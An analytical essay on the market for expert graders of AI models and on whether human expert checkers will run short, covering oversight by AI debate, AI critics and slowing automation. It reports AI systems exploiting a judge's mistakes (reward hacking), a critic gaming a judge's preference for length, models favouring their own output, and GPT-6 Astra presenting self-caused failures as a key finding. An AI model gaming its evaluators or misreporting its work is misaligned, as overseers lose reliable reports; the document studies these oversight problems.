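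These headcounts are a poor measure of how much work there is. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but earlier in the year about 30,000 people worked for the company in a typical week. Revenue is a better measure. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The contractors' share would be roughly $409 million, or $82 for each of the five million, so most of them can have done little or no paid work. Divided among 30,000 people, it is about $525 a week each. At $90 an hour, it would pay for about 4,500 people working full time.

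Pay rates vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives the median hourly rate that each company advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

| Field | Lowest company median | Highest company median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
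| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

Some of the gap is because the companies hire in different countries. But even among jobs in law, medicine and finance that are open to Americans, median pay ranges from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The best-known rates are for unusual specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

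A high hourly rate does not guarantee a steady income. Huxiu reports that Katya, a marketing writer who had lost her work to AI, joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. She had been counting on the pay for a deposit on a flat. Mercor also ended Musen, a project on which about 5,000 people had worked, and offered a new one at a lower hourly rate, promising steadier work.

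Most graders are independent contractors, so in the United States they have no right to the minimum wage or overtime pay. Several have sued, arguing that the companies control their work closely enough to be their employers. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle one such case (King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*). Another suit accuses Surge AI of misclassifying workers (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*). A third, filed in Texas in May 2026, accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). The next month, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

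Mercor's plans suggest that it expects to need less human labour for each dollar it earns. In July it agreed to buy Deeptune, which builds copies of business software in which AI agents can practise. In a copy of an accounting program, for example, an agent could try to reconcile a month's payments, and the software could check whether the final balance was right. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44% of its revenue. If revenue tripled by then, they could still receive about twice as much money as they do now.

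### The Codifier's Curse

The video editor Katie Williams, who spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was "training AI to take my job someday", according to Futurism. Catalini and colleagues call this situation the Codifier's Curse. An expert who applies her judgement for pay leaves a record of it, and the record helps AI to do without her. In their model, society's stock of recorded knowledge grows in two ways:

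growth in recorded knowledge = results of research + β × (hours of expert judgement)

The capture rate, β, is the amount of usable knowledge recorded per hour of judgement. It rises when firms log more of what their experts do. Experts add to the record when they sell rubrics to Mercor, but also when a lawyer corrects an AI draft at her own firm or a scientist publishes a paper.

Experts might agree to grade AI models even if they all end up worse off. Suppose 100 experts could each earn $20,000 from grading, and each one who does it lowers every expert's future earnings, including her own, by $500. Grading leaves her $19,500 better off, whatever the others do. But if all 100 do it, each earns $20,000 and loses $50,000 in future earnings.

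The curse applies only if recorded judgement helps AI with cases that nobody has recorded. It also requires experts to be easy to replace, since otherwise an expert could stop the recording by refusing to take part. Finally, AI has to take away more work than it creates. If better models led to more legal disputes and contracts, lawyers could sell their judgement and still be busy.

### Does recorded judgement work on new cases?

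Developers are betting that it does. Fortune (2026) presents Mercor's business as a challenge to the belief that human judgement is beyond AI. The café rubric might teach a model to check the notice period and method of delivery in any contract, not just a lease, but it can't teach the model that a particular landlord always agrees to a late notice if the tenant offers a month's rent.

Experts may pass tacit knowledge on to a model even though they cannot write it into a rubric. If a radiologist prefers one of two reports but cannot say why, her choice is still a record, and a model trained on thousands of such choices may learn whatever she was responding to. Tacit knowledge therefore gives experts less protection than Polanyi's account of masters and apprentices suggests.

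Catalini and colleagues assume that the capture rate is positive but do not measure it. Their formula is also too simple because it treats the ten-thousandth hour of judgement as adding as much as the first. A developer that already has 5,000 lease problems will gain little from another ordinary lease and will want unusual ones. Catalini and colleagues recognise that experts earn their premium on unusual cases. In their account, each unusual case an expert solves and records becomes an ordinary one for AI, which leaves fewer problems that only she can handle.

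GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Raju's unpublished physics problems, and tests like this are the best evidence that models can go beyond recorded answers. But the result does not show how much of that ability came from experts' grading and how much from textbooks, papers or practice on problems with checkable answers. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model with property lawyers' rubrics and another without them, then asking pensions lawyers to grade both on pensions problems. If the first copy did better, the property lawyers' judgement would have transferred to pensions law.

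Some judgement also goes out of date. When a court changes the rules on notice by email, the café rubric will reward the wrong answer until somebody corrects it. Foody argues that models also lack knowledge of each company's own policies and standards. He sells that knowledge, so he has a reason to exaggerate the need for it, but banks do have different rules for approving loans. Correcting rubrics and supplying company knowledge give experts continuing work, though perhaps for fewer of them.

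### Would one expert's refusal change anything?

An expert who refuses the work usually doesn't stop it from being done. If a property lawyer refuses to write the café problem, Mercor can ask another. Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion, since a rival would take the money. Experts who refuse are in an even worse position than in the example of the 100 experts, because a developer may need only ten of them. Ninety could refuse, and lose $20,000 each, without stopping the work.

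An expert's refusal matters more when very few people have the same skill. OpenAI could not easily have replaced Arthur Jaffe or Michael Douglas on the committee that checked its Yang–Mills proof. Experts who are this hard to replace could set conditions, such as money to train students or a share of later revenue.

Larger groups would have to act together. American law protects employees who bargain collectively, but it does not give independent contractors the same protection, and contractors who agree on a price may break competition law. If courts decided in the lawsuits over employment status that graders were employees, the graders could not only claim overtime but also form unions and negotiate over how developers use their work. Unionized graders would still face competition from experts in other countries.

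It also isn't obvious that experts should refuse this work. A café owner who gets sound legal advice from AI for a few cents may never have been able to afford a lawyer. The curse harms experts, but it harms society only if AI reduces the number of experts faster than it reduces the need for people who can check its work.

Catalini and colleagues advise experts to keep moving into related problems that AI has not yet learned to solve. A property lawyer might learn planning law in a year or two, but a radiologist who wanted to become a surgeon would have to start another residency, so whole professions cannot keep ahead of AI in this way.

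### Does grading take experts away from practice and teaching?

The market looks too small to matter for most professions. If Mercor buys work equivalent to that of 4,500 full-time workers across every field and many countries, the whole market may employ a few tens of thousands of people, while the United States alone has more than a million lawyers. Many experts also have little financial reason to leave their professions. An American radiologist who earns average pay and works 2,000 hours a year makes about $285 an hour, well above the highest company median for medicine.

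The people who do this work often have time to spare. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who grade in their free time, and recent holders of advanced degrees who can't find work. Grading may help someone who has lost her job keep her judgement in practice until she finds a new one.

Grading AI output could reduce the time experts spend teaching more than the time they spend practising. A doctor who grades for four hours on a Saturday still sees her patients on Monday, but she might otherwise have spent those hours preparing cases for trainees, which usually pays less or nothing. Nobody appears to have measured how much teaching experts give up. The loss would be most serious in a small specialism. If only 30 people could teach it and a developer hired five of them, students could be left without supervisors.

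Grading could also make ordinary checking more expensive, which might lead firms to skip it. If a small hospital had to pay its specialists 20% more to compete with developers' offers, it might ask them to check fewer cases. But there is no sign yet that grading has raised professional pay in general.

### Does it attract beginners, or train them?

High pay for experts might persuade more people to become experts. Data annotator, someone who labels or grades training data, is now fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs, PYMNTS reports. That shows that people are moving into the work, but not that anyone has chosen a medical or law degree because of it. A student who starts five years of training in 2026 would have to believe that developers will still pay well for her judgement in 2031. One Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never again earn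 as much as they do now. If students look ahead as carefully as the engineers in Ryoo and Rosen's study did, they will give little weight to a boom in grading work.

The market could help beginners more by paying them to practise checking work. Handshake AI recruits students and new graduates as well as experienced professionals. A law graduate who writes rubrics has to decide exactly what makes an answer good, and one who grades 40 answers a week sees more mistakes than most trainees do. As AI takes over drafting, training and grading AI models may be one of the few junior jobs that consist mainly of checking work.

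But practice teaches little without feedback, as Bainbridge argued, and graders often get little of it. Other workers reviewed Katya's tasks after she finished them, and managers never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on American data workers in general, lists inadequate training, unclear performance measures and dead-end jobs among the workers' complaints. A graduate bound by a confidentiality agreement may also be unable to show a future employer what she has done.

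There is no good evidence on whether grading makes beginners better at checking, but it would be fairly easy to get. A company with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them at random, then test all the applicants on finding planted errors at the start and again six months later. If those who had graded improved more than those who had not, the work would have training value.

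The companies could probably increase that value cheaply. If the reviewer, at $150 an hour, spent ten minutes explaining to a graduate why her rubric had missed the email point, that would add $25 to a task that costs several hundred dollars. The company would get better rubrics later, but so would its rivals, because graders can work for several companies at once. A more severe version of this problem discourages law firms from training juniors.

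### Is high pay a sign that experts are scarce?

A rate of $400 an hour may have causes other than a shortage of experts. A developer may use one rubric to improve a model that answers millions of legal questions, so it can afford to pay far more than a single client could. High rates also compensate experts for cancelled projects and the lack of benefits. Recruiters advertise the top of the range because it attracts applicants.

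The large pay gaps between companies are evidence against a general shortage. If lawyers were scarce everywhere, a company offering $20 an hour should find almost none, unless its task was much easier or it hired in poorer countries. Mercor has five million people in its network and about 30,000 working in a typical week, which also suggests that willing people outnumber jobs, though many may lack the particular skill a project needs.

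In a real shortage, rates for the same kind of task would keep rising, jobs would stay open longer, or companies would accept less experienced people. AITraining.jobs recalculates its rates every day, so in a few years its records could help show whether a shortage is developing. Rates also depend on demand, though, and could fall for a rare specialism if developers stopped testing their models in it.

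### Testing a model after the experts have retired

Developers test AI models on only part of the economy's work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, with the tasks that make up 923 American occupations. Only 208 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. A lack of experts probably explains few of these gaps, since test designers also avoid physical work and jobs that few customers want to automate. Still, many fields would have almost no written tests to use if their experts retired.

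Suppose the last engineers who can assess old masonry dams are about to retire, and a developer wants to know whether its model can take over their work. The developer could pay them to write a test before they leave. If each problem and its rubric took four hours at $200 an hour, 1,000 problems would cost $800,000. Written tests can outlast the people who designed them, as the tests for Fogbank did.

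The test would slowly lose its value. If changes in regulations, materials and weather made 10% of the problems out of date each year, 59% would still be right after five years and 35% after ten. Nobody left in the field could tell which problems were still right. A model might also score well because some of the problems had leaked into its training data, and then only an expert could write replacements.

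The developer could ask engineers who work on concrete dams to grade the model instead. They would catch a mistake about water pressure but might miss one about how mortar from the 1890s decays. The developer could also wait to see whether the model's assessments were right. That works for tax returns, which the authorities may reject within a year, but a dam can stand for decades with a serious fault.

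Replacing 100 problems a year to keep the test up to date would take about 400 hours, a fifth of one person's job. But that person would need to keep inspecting real dams and would eventually need a successor, so the developer would be paying for a small training programme as well as a test. A dam owner or its insurer has a stronger reason to pay for this than a developer does for one minor field, because the owner or insurer would bear much of the cost if the model approved a dam that later failed.

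## If expert checkers run short: more checking by AI or slower automation

As the last engineers who can assess an old masonry dam retire, its owner has three ways to keep checking an AI system's work: have a second AI system check it, limit AI to as much work as the remaining engineers can check, or pay to train new engineers. A profession short of experts has much the same choice.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute and researchers at Google DeepMind study scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge reliably alone. Three members of the US Congress have drafted a bill that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for training people and for better checking tools, and Ide similarly wants subsidies for junior jobs with good mentors.

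The fewer experts hospitals and law firms have in 2035, the more they would need to rely on AI checkers or slow automation. But they would also have fewer people who could find out whether the AI checkers work. If they limited AI work to what people can check, the limit would tighten each year as the number of checkers fell. Suppose a law firm's reviewers can check 200 AI-drafted contracts a week, and the firm drafts no more than that. If 5% of the reviewers leave each year and nobody replaces them, the limit falls to about 155 contracts a week after five years.

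### How a debate between AI systems works

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Suppose a hospital manager with no legal training wants to know whether a 300-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices without warning. One copy of an AI model argues that it does not, because clause 14 requires notice. Another copy argues that it does, because a definition on page 212 counts a post on the supplier's website as notice. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, and the manager decides who is right. She has to read only the two passages the copies found, instead of all 300 pages.

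Developers can also use debate to train models by rewarding the copy that convinces the judge. They hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would lead models to argue honestly. But if a false argument can be just as convincing as a true one, the same training would teach models to mislead people.

In theory, the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied problems that a circuit of s simple logical steps can solve, and proved that

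bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

A bit is a single yes-or-no fact. For a problem with a million steps, the judge needs at most about 23 bits, and doubling the size of the problem adds only one. A few experts could oversee an enormous amount of professional work if it were like this. But the proof assumes an exactly defined problem and a judge who reads each bit correctly, and whether a clause is in the hospital's interest is not an exactly defined problem.

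### Does debate help people judge work beyond their skill?

In the largest recent experiment, debate improved people's judgments, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. Each participant picked one of two statements, read arguments by copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. In the main debate test, each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

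Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a statement that could be true or false, did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). An earlier experiment with claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had a similar result. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who had started with mainstream views.

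An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than guessing between two answers. GPT-5.2, one of the weaker models that Carro and colleagues also used as judges, was right 84.9% of the time before it read any debate. The comparison favors the model because the researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs. But it suggests that for questions like these, asking a good model could work better than showing a debate to someone with no training.

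Some of the judges knew when they were likely to be right. An organisation that accepted only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence would keep about 28% of them and need an expert for the other 72%. Three-quarters of the verdicts it kept would be correct. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but having people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

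Outside an experiment, a judge usually knows which answer the AI prefers and that the AI is normally right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this situation with a 2023 version of GPT-4. In one study, 192 people answered questions on which the model was right 75% of the time, so always agreeing with it would also give 75% accuracy. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In another study, people checked the model's answers by searching the internet and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

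Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, but while it lasts, it is a reason to prefer trained judges to untrained ones.

Debate may also become less effective as the AI systems get further ahead of the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 research that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at any given gap in ability, but all four methods did worse as the stronger system improved.

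### Training a model with an AI critic

A critic can also help an AI judge train a model that is better than the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution, and another wrote a critique of up to 150 words. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. Each copy's score was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used these scores for reinforcement learning.

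Without a critic, the solver's score kept rising while its answers got worse, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it with the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last of these results. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for that.

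The critic could also exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues could measure how well the judge did because they had the correct answers. In a field without an answer key, such as contract drafting, an expert might have to notice that the critic was winning with long but bad arguments. The experiment involved no human judges, so it is better evidence that AI critics can improve training than that they can replace experts.

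### When AI checkers make the same mistakes

Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors will all miss the same error only once in a thousand if their misses are unrelated, but they could together miss 100 in a thousand if they have the same blind spots. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI therefore creates false confidence. The AI check is cheap, so a company appears to have verified more of its work, but errors the two systems share still get through. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, they call it a "tempting shortcut".

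*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers evidence of such shared errors. The study examined 83 cases in which a specialised AI judge was confident but disagreed with the correct label. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three other AI judges was the same wrong answer, so taking a vote among more judges would hardly have helped. When several AI judges disagree with a label, the label itself may sometimes be wrong, but someone who knows the subject has to check whether it is.

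AI systems may also be too generous to AI-written work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra reviewing that report might well make the same mistake.

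Other evidence suggests that AI checkers can complement one another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Combining checkers worked here because an error counted as caught if any one system flagged it, whereas in a vote most of the judges have to be right.

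Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could use up much of the time saved. For example, Cao reports that about 20% of the security reports sent to the open-source project cURL in 2025 were AI-generated, while the share of all reports that described a real fault fell to about 5%. At that rate, maintainers read about 20 reports to find one real fault.

People and AI seem to notice different things, which is a reason to use both. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared reviews of 72 data-analysis projects. AI reviewers found technical errors that people missed, but were worse at interpreting the statistics and applying subject knowledge. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One wrote that an AI reviewer had raised a major issue that no human reviewer mentioned, while another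 thought that some human comments could only have come from years of experience.

Catalini and colleagues are right that shared errors make a series of AI checks look safer than it is. But they assume in their model how much the systems' errors overlap, rather than measuring it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 447* that he liked their ideas but suspected some of the economic theory was there for show. On present evidence, the overlap is large in some tasks and small in others, so an organisation would need to measure it before relying on AI checkers.

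### How many experts would it take to test AI checkers?

Checking an AI checker takes far fewer people than checking everything it approves. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts at rating the sources behind a piece of writing, using about 146 items. The AI scored 0.81 at sorting sources into six types and 0.97 at recognising those under state control, where 1 means no mistakes.

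A test of 146 items can show that a checker is good, but not that its mistakes are very rare. An organisation would have to give a checker about 300 faulty items, and see it catch every one, to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of serious errors. If experts needed two hours to prepare each item, that would take 600 hours. A profession that needed a separate test for each of 50 specialisms would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 people working full time for a year. Showing that the checker misses fewer than one serious error in a thousand would take ten times as many items and about 150 people.

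So a field with 1,000 seniors could probably test its AI checkers with a fraction of them. But it could not get 15 good testers by training only 15 beginners, because some would leave and others would not be good enough. As with the dam test, the testers would also have to keep working on real cases and replacing old test items.

Experts can be poor checkers of AI judges, too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. That gives a d′ of about 1.13 on Gan and Gan's measure, worse than a reviewer who catches half of all errors with 5% false alarms. Three such experts would together catch 82% of the errors if their misses were unrelated, but experts can also miss the same errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners predicted the results of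 50 tests that compared two versions of a product. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. For predictions like these, the actual outcome is a better standard than expert opinion.

Experts are also needed to test whether scalable oversight works. In a method called sandwiching, researchers give non-experts an AI assistant and see whether they can match experts' answers. For example, the hospital manager could use debate to judge 100 contract clauses that lawyers had already assessed, and the lawyers' assessments would be needed to score hers. If she did nearly as well as the lawyers, the hospital would have some reason to trust the method on clauses that no lawyer had seen.

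### Slowing automation to the speed of human checking

The best argument for slowing automation is that even if AI checking works one day, mistakes will spread in the meantime. Christian Catalini himself told Murray that unverified work builds up like "technical debt", the repairs a software team leaves for later when it takes shortcuts. He gave the example of the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. Slower automation would leave fewer mistakes to repair and give people time to test AI checkers and train human ones.

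A government could slow the development of more capable models. In the United States, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have written a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline of AI safety legislation in November 2026 (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, put government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is also not law, would instead require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

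Limiting new models would not stop a law firm from using existing ones for junior work. If the limit took effect when AI could draft contracts well but not check them reliably, it would prolong the period in which firms most need human checkers but have little reason to train them. A government worried about the supply of experts would therefore have to support training as well as limit capabilities.

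A government or profession could also limit the use of AI so that people check all of its work. The law firm in the earlier example would then draft only 200 contracts a week, even if AI could draft 2,000. The firm could instead draft all 2,000 and have people check a random 200. If 5% of the contracts had a serious mistake, the reviewers would look at about ten of the 100 faulty ones. The firm would learn roughly how often AI went wrong, but about 90 faulty contracts would remain in use. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to rely on samples like this because the number of reviewers cannot grow as fast as AI's output.

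Slower automation also harms people who would benefit from AI. In the Swedish mammography trial, for every 1,000 cancers among the women screened, radiologists with AI found about 67 more at screening than those without it. A health service that waited ten years to adopt such a system, to be sure of its checkers, would miss cancers it could have found. A company that delayed AI-written marketing reports might lose little. Limiting automation therefore makes more sense where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and where AI has not already done well in a good trial.

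Competition is the other main objection. Catalini and colleagues model two rival countries, each of which cares about its capability compared with the other's:

relative security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Suppose ψ is 1 and each country would reach a capability of 10 by racing or 8 by slowing down. If only one slows down, it scores −2 and its rival scores 2. If both race or both slow down, each scores zero, but slowing down gives both more time for checking. In this example, an agreement to slow down would leave neither country less secure, though each could gain by breaking it. The countries would need a way to detect cheating, and would still give up some of AI's other benefits.

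A national limit could remove the same pressure between companies in one country, since all of them would have to obey it. Catalini still prefers to change incentives. Murray reports that Catalini thinks competition makes it unrealistic to restrict AI to assisting people, but that companies should automate only as fast as they can trust the results.

### Making it worthwhile to keep human checkers

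One such incentive is liability. Suppose an unchecked contract has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, so the expected loss is $2,000, and a proper check costs $900. If the firm had to pay only 30% of the loss, checking would save it an expected $600, so it would skip the check, but it would check if it had to pay for the whole loss. Catalini and colleagues therefore support strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the harm they cause.

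Liability, like the EU's duty to appoint overseers, raises demand for checking but doesn't train anyone. Firms could meet that demand with AI if insurers accepted it. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to treat the means of checking as public goods, including simulated practice for people who can no longer learn on the job and collections of expert-verified cases for testing AI. These collections would help whichever way AI develops, because people could practise on them and developers could use them to test AI checkers.

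Another proposal, which Clark highlights, is that AI should return to a cautious default when people can no longer oversee it properly. In the benefits office, the AI could keep paying existing claimants but stop rejecting new claims until an officer was available. This would limit the harm from a temporary shortage of officers, but claims awaiting an officer would still pile up if nobody trained replacements.

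### What would change each side's mind?

Supporters of AI checking should become less confident if different AI systems kept missing the same serious errors that experts found, or if people who judged debates did no better than people who always agreed with the AI. If professions also turned out to be training plenty of experts, there would be a good case for relying on those experts instead.

The case for slowing automation would weaken if non-experts with AI help repeatedly matched experts at checking, and kept doing so as the models they checked improved. The case also depends on whether the extra time would produce more human checkers. A two-year delay is too short to train an expert who needs eight years, and it would not help if employers hired no juniors during that time.

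Both sides therefore need to know how many juniors are starting, how many later qualify, and how well those who qualify find planted errors. Few professions publish all three figures. Until they do, people who disagree about whether to expect a shortage could see the same results from AI checkers and reasonably support different policies.

### A shortage in the 2030s and AI forecasts for 2028

The shortage may arrive after AI has changed what professions need. In the worked example of a field with 1,000 seniors, a five-year hiring cut that began in 2025 would first reduce the number of seniors in 2033, and the number would be lowest in 2037. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, it will be at least five years before the number of seniors starts to fall in the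 example.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. Measurements of AI's abilities also show very fast progress. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that, on mostly software tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in autumn 2028.

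Completing half of such tasks is not enough for most employers. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. At the same pace, AI would reach 2,000 hours at that higher standard about seven months later, in 2029, which is still well before 2033. But these are extrapolations from software, where models get quick feedback, and completing a task is different from recognising someone else's mistake. Epoch AI's models still fell short on ordinary research tasks in November 2026.

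Slowing AI by law would take time too. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the start of 2029. That could be too late to affect the developments the AI Futures Project expects before 2028, but early enough to affect the 2030s if progress is slower.

### If AI soon checks reliably

Suppose that by 2028 AI systems can find errors in contracts, code and scans better than nearly any expert. Most professions could then manage with far fewer human checkers, and a drop from 1,000 seniors to 887 in 2037 would do little harm. Adding people could even make the checking worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than AI alone on tasks where AI was better than people. Most of those experiments used older and simpler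 systems, but the finding is a good reason not to require human approval just for reassurance.

People would still have to show that the AI checkers were this good. In the worked example, the field keeps all its seniors until 2033, so until then experts who learned the work before AI took it over could test the AI checkers. A profession should use those years to collect verified cases and prepare others with planted errors. It would then need a small supply of new experts to renew the tests, investigate failures and take over in an emergency.

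### If AI soon exceeds what any expert can judge

AI could also produce work that no expert can assess, such as a design for a new drug whose effects nobody can predict. Training more experts in the usual way would not solve this, because they could not assess the work either. The case for slowing automation is strongest here, because the only other protection would be checking methods that work for people who know much less than the AI. The debate experiments suggest that those methods are not yet good enough.

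Experts could still run sandwiching experiments on the hardest work they understand, to see whether an oversight method succeeds before anyone relies on it for harder work. They could also judge parts of a larger argument. A chemist who didn't understand a whole drug design could still tell whether one reaction in it was possible. For this, a profession needs a modest number of very good experts, like the five physicists who checked the Yang–Mills proof, and it can take decades to produce them.

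### If AI does junior work for decades but cannot check it reliably

The supply of new experts matters most if AI remains able to replace juniors but not their seniors. Epoch AI's October results illustrate this situation. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues concluded that a person would still have to evaluate the work and fix each mistake. If that person had to be a senior, and employers had permanently halved junior hiring from 2025, the field in the worked example would have only 689 people to do this work in 2051.

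Given how quickly AI is improving, this seems unlikely to last for decades in software or mathematics. It is more plausible where mistakes take years to appear, as in assessing old dams, or where the work depends on facts that nobody has recorded. Laws could also prolong it by requiring a human signature long after AI had become a better checker, or by freezing AI's capabilities at a point where its work still needs human checking. Forecasts of AI progress can also be wrong. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, when some people predicted that AI would soon replace them, they would have run short.

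Continuing to train people can be worthwhile even if this outcome is unlikely. In the worked example, employers hire 250 fewer juniors during a five-year cut, which eventually leaves the field with 125 fewer seniors. If 5% of seniors leave each year, each of them would have worked for 20 years on average, so the field loses 2,500 years of senior work. If training each junior costs $100,000 more than the junior's work is worth, avoiding the cut would cost $25 million. With only a one-in-five chance that the field will need those seniors, training them would still pay for itself if each lost year of senior work would cost society more than $50,000. Because the benefits come years after the cost, 4% interest raises that figure to about $120,000. A hospital or dam inspectorate could easily lose that much from one serious mistake, but a company that produces marketing reports probably would not.
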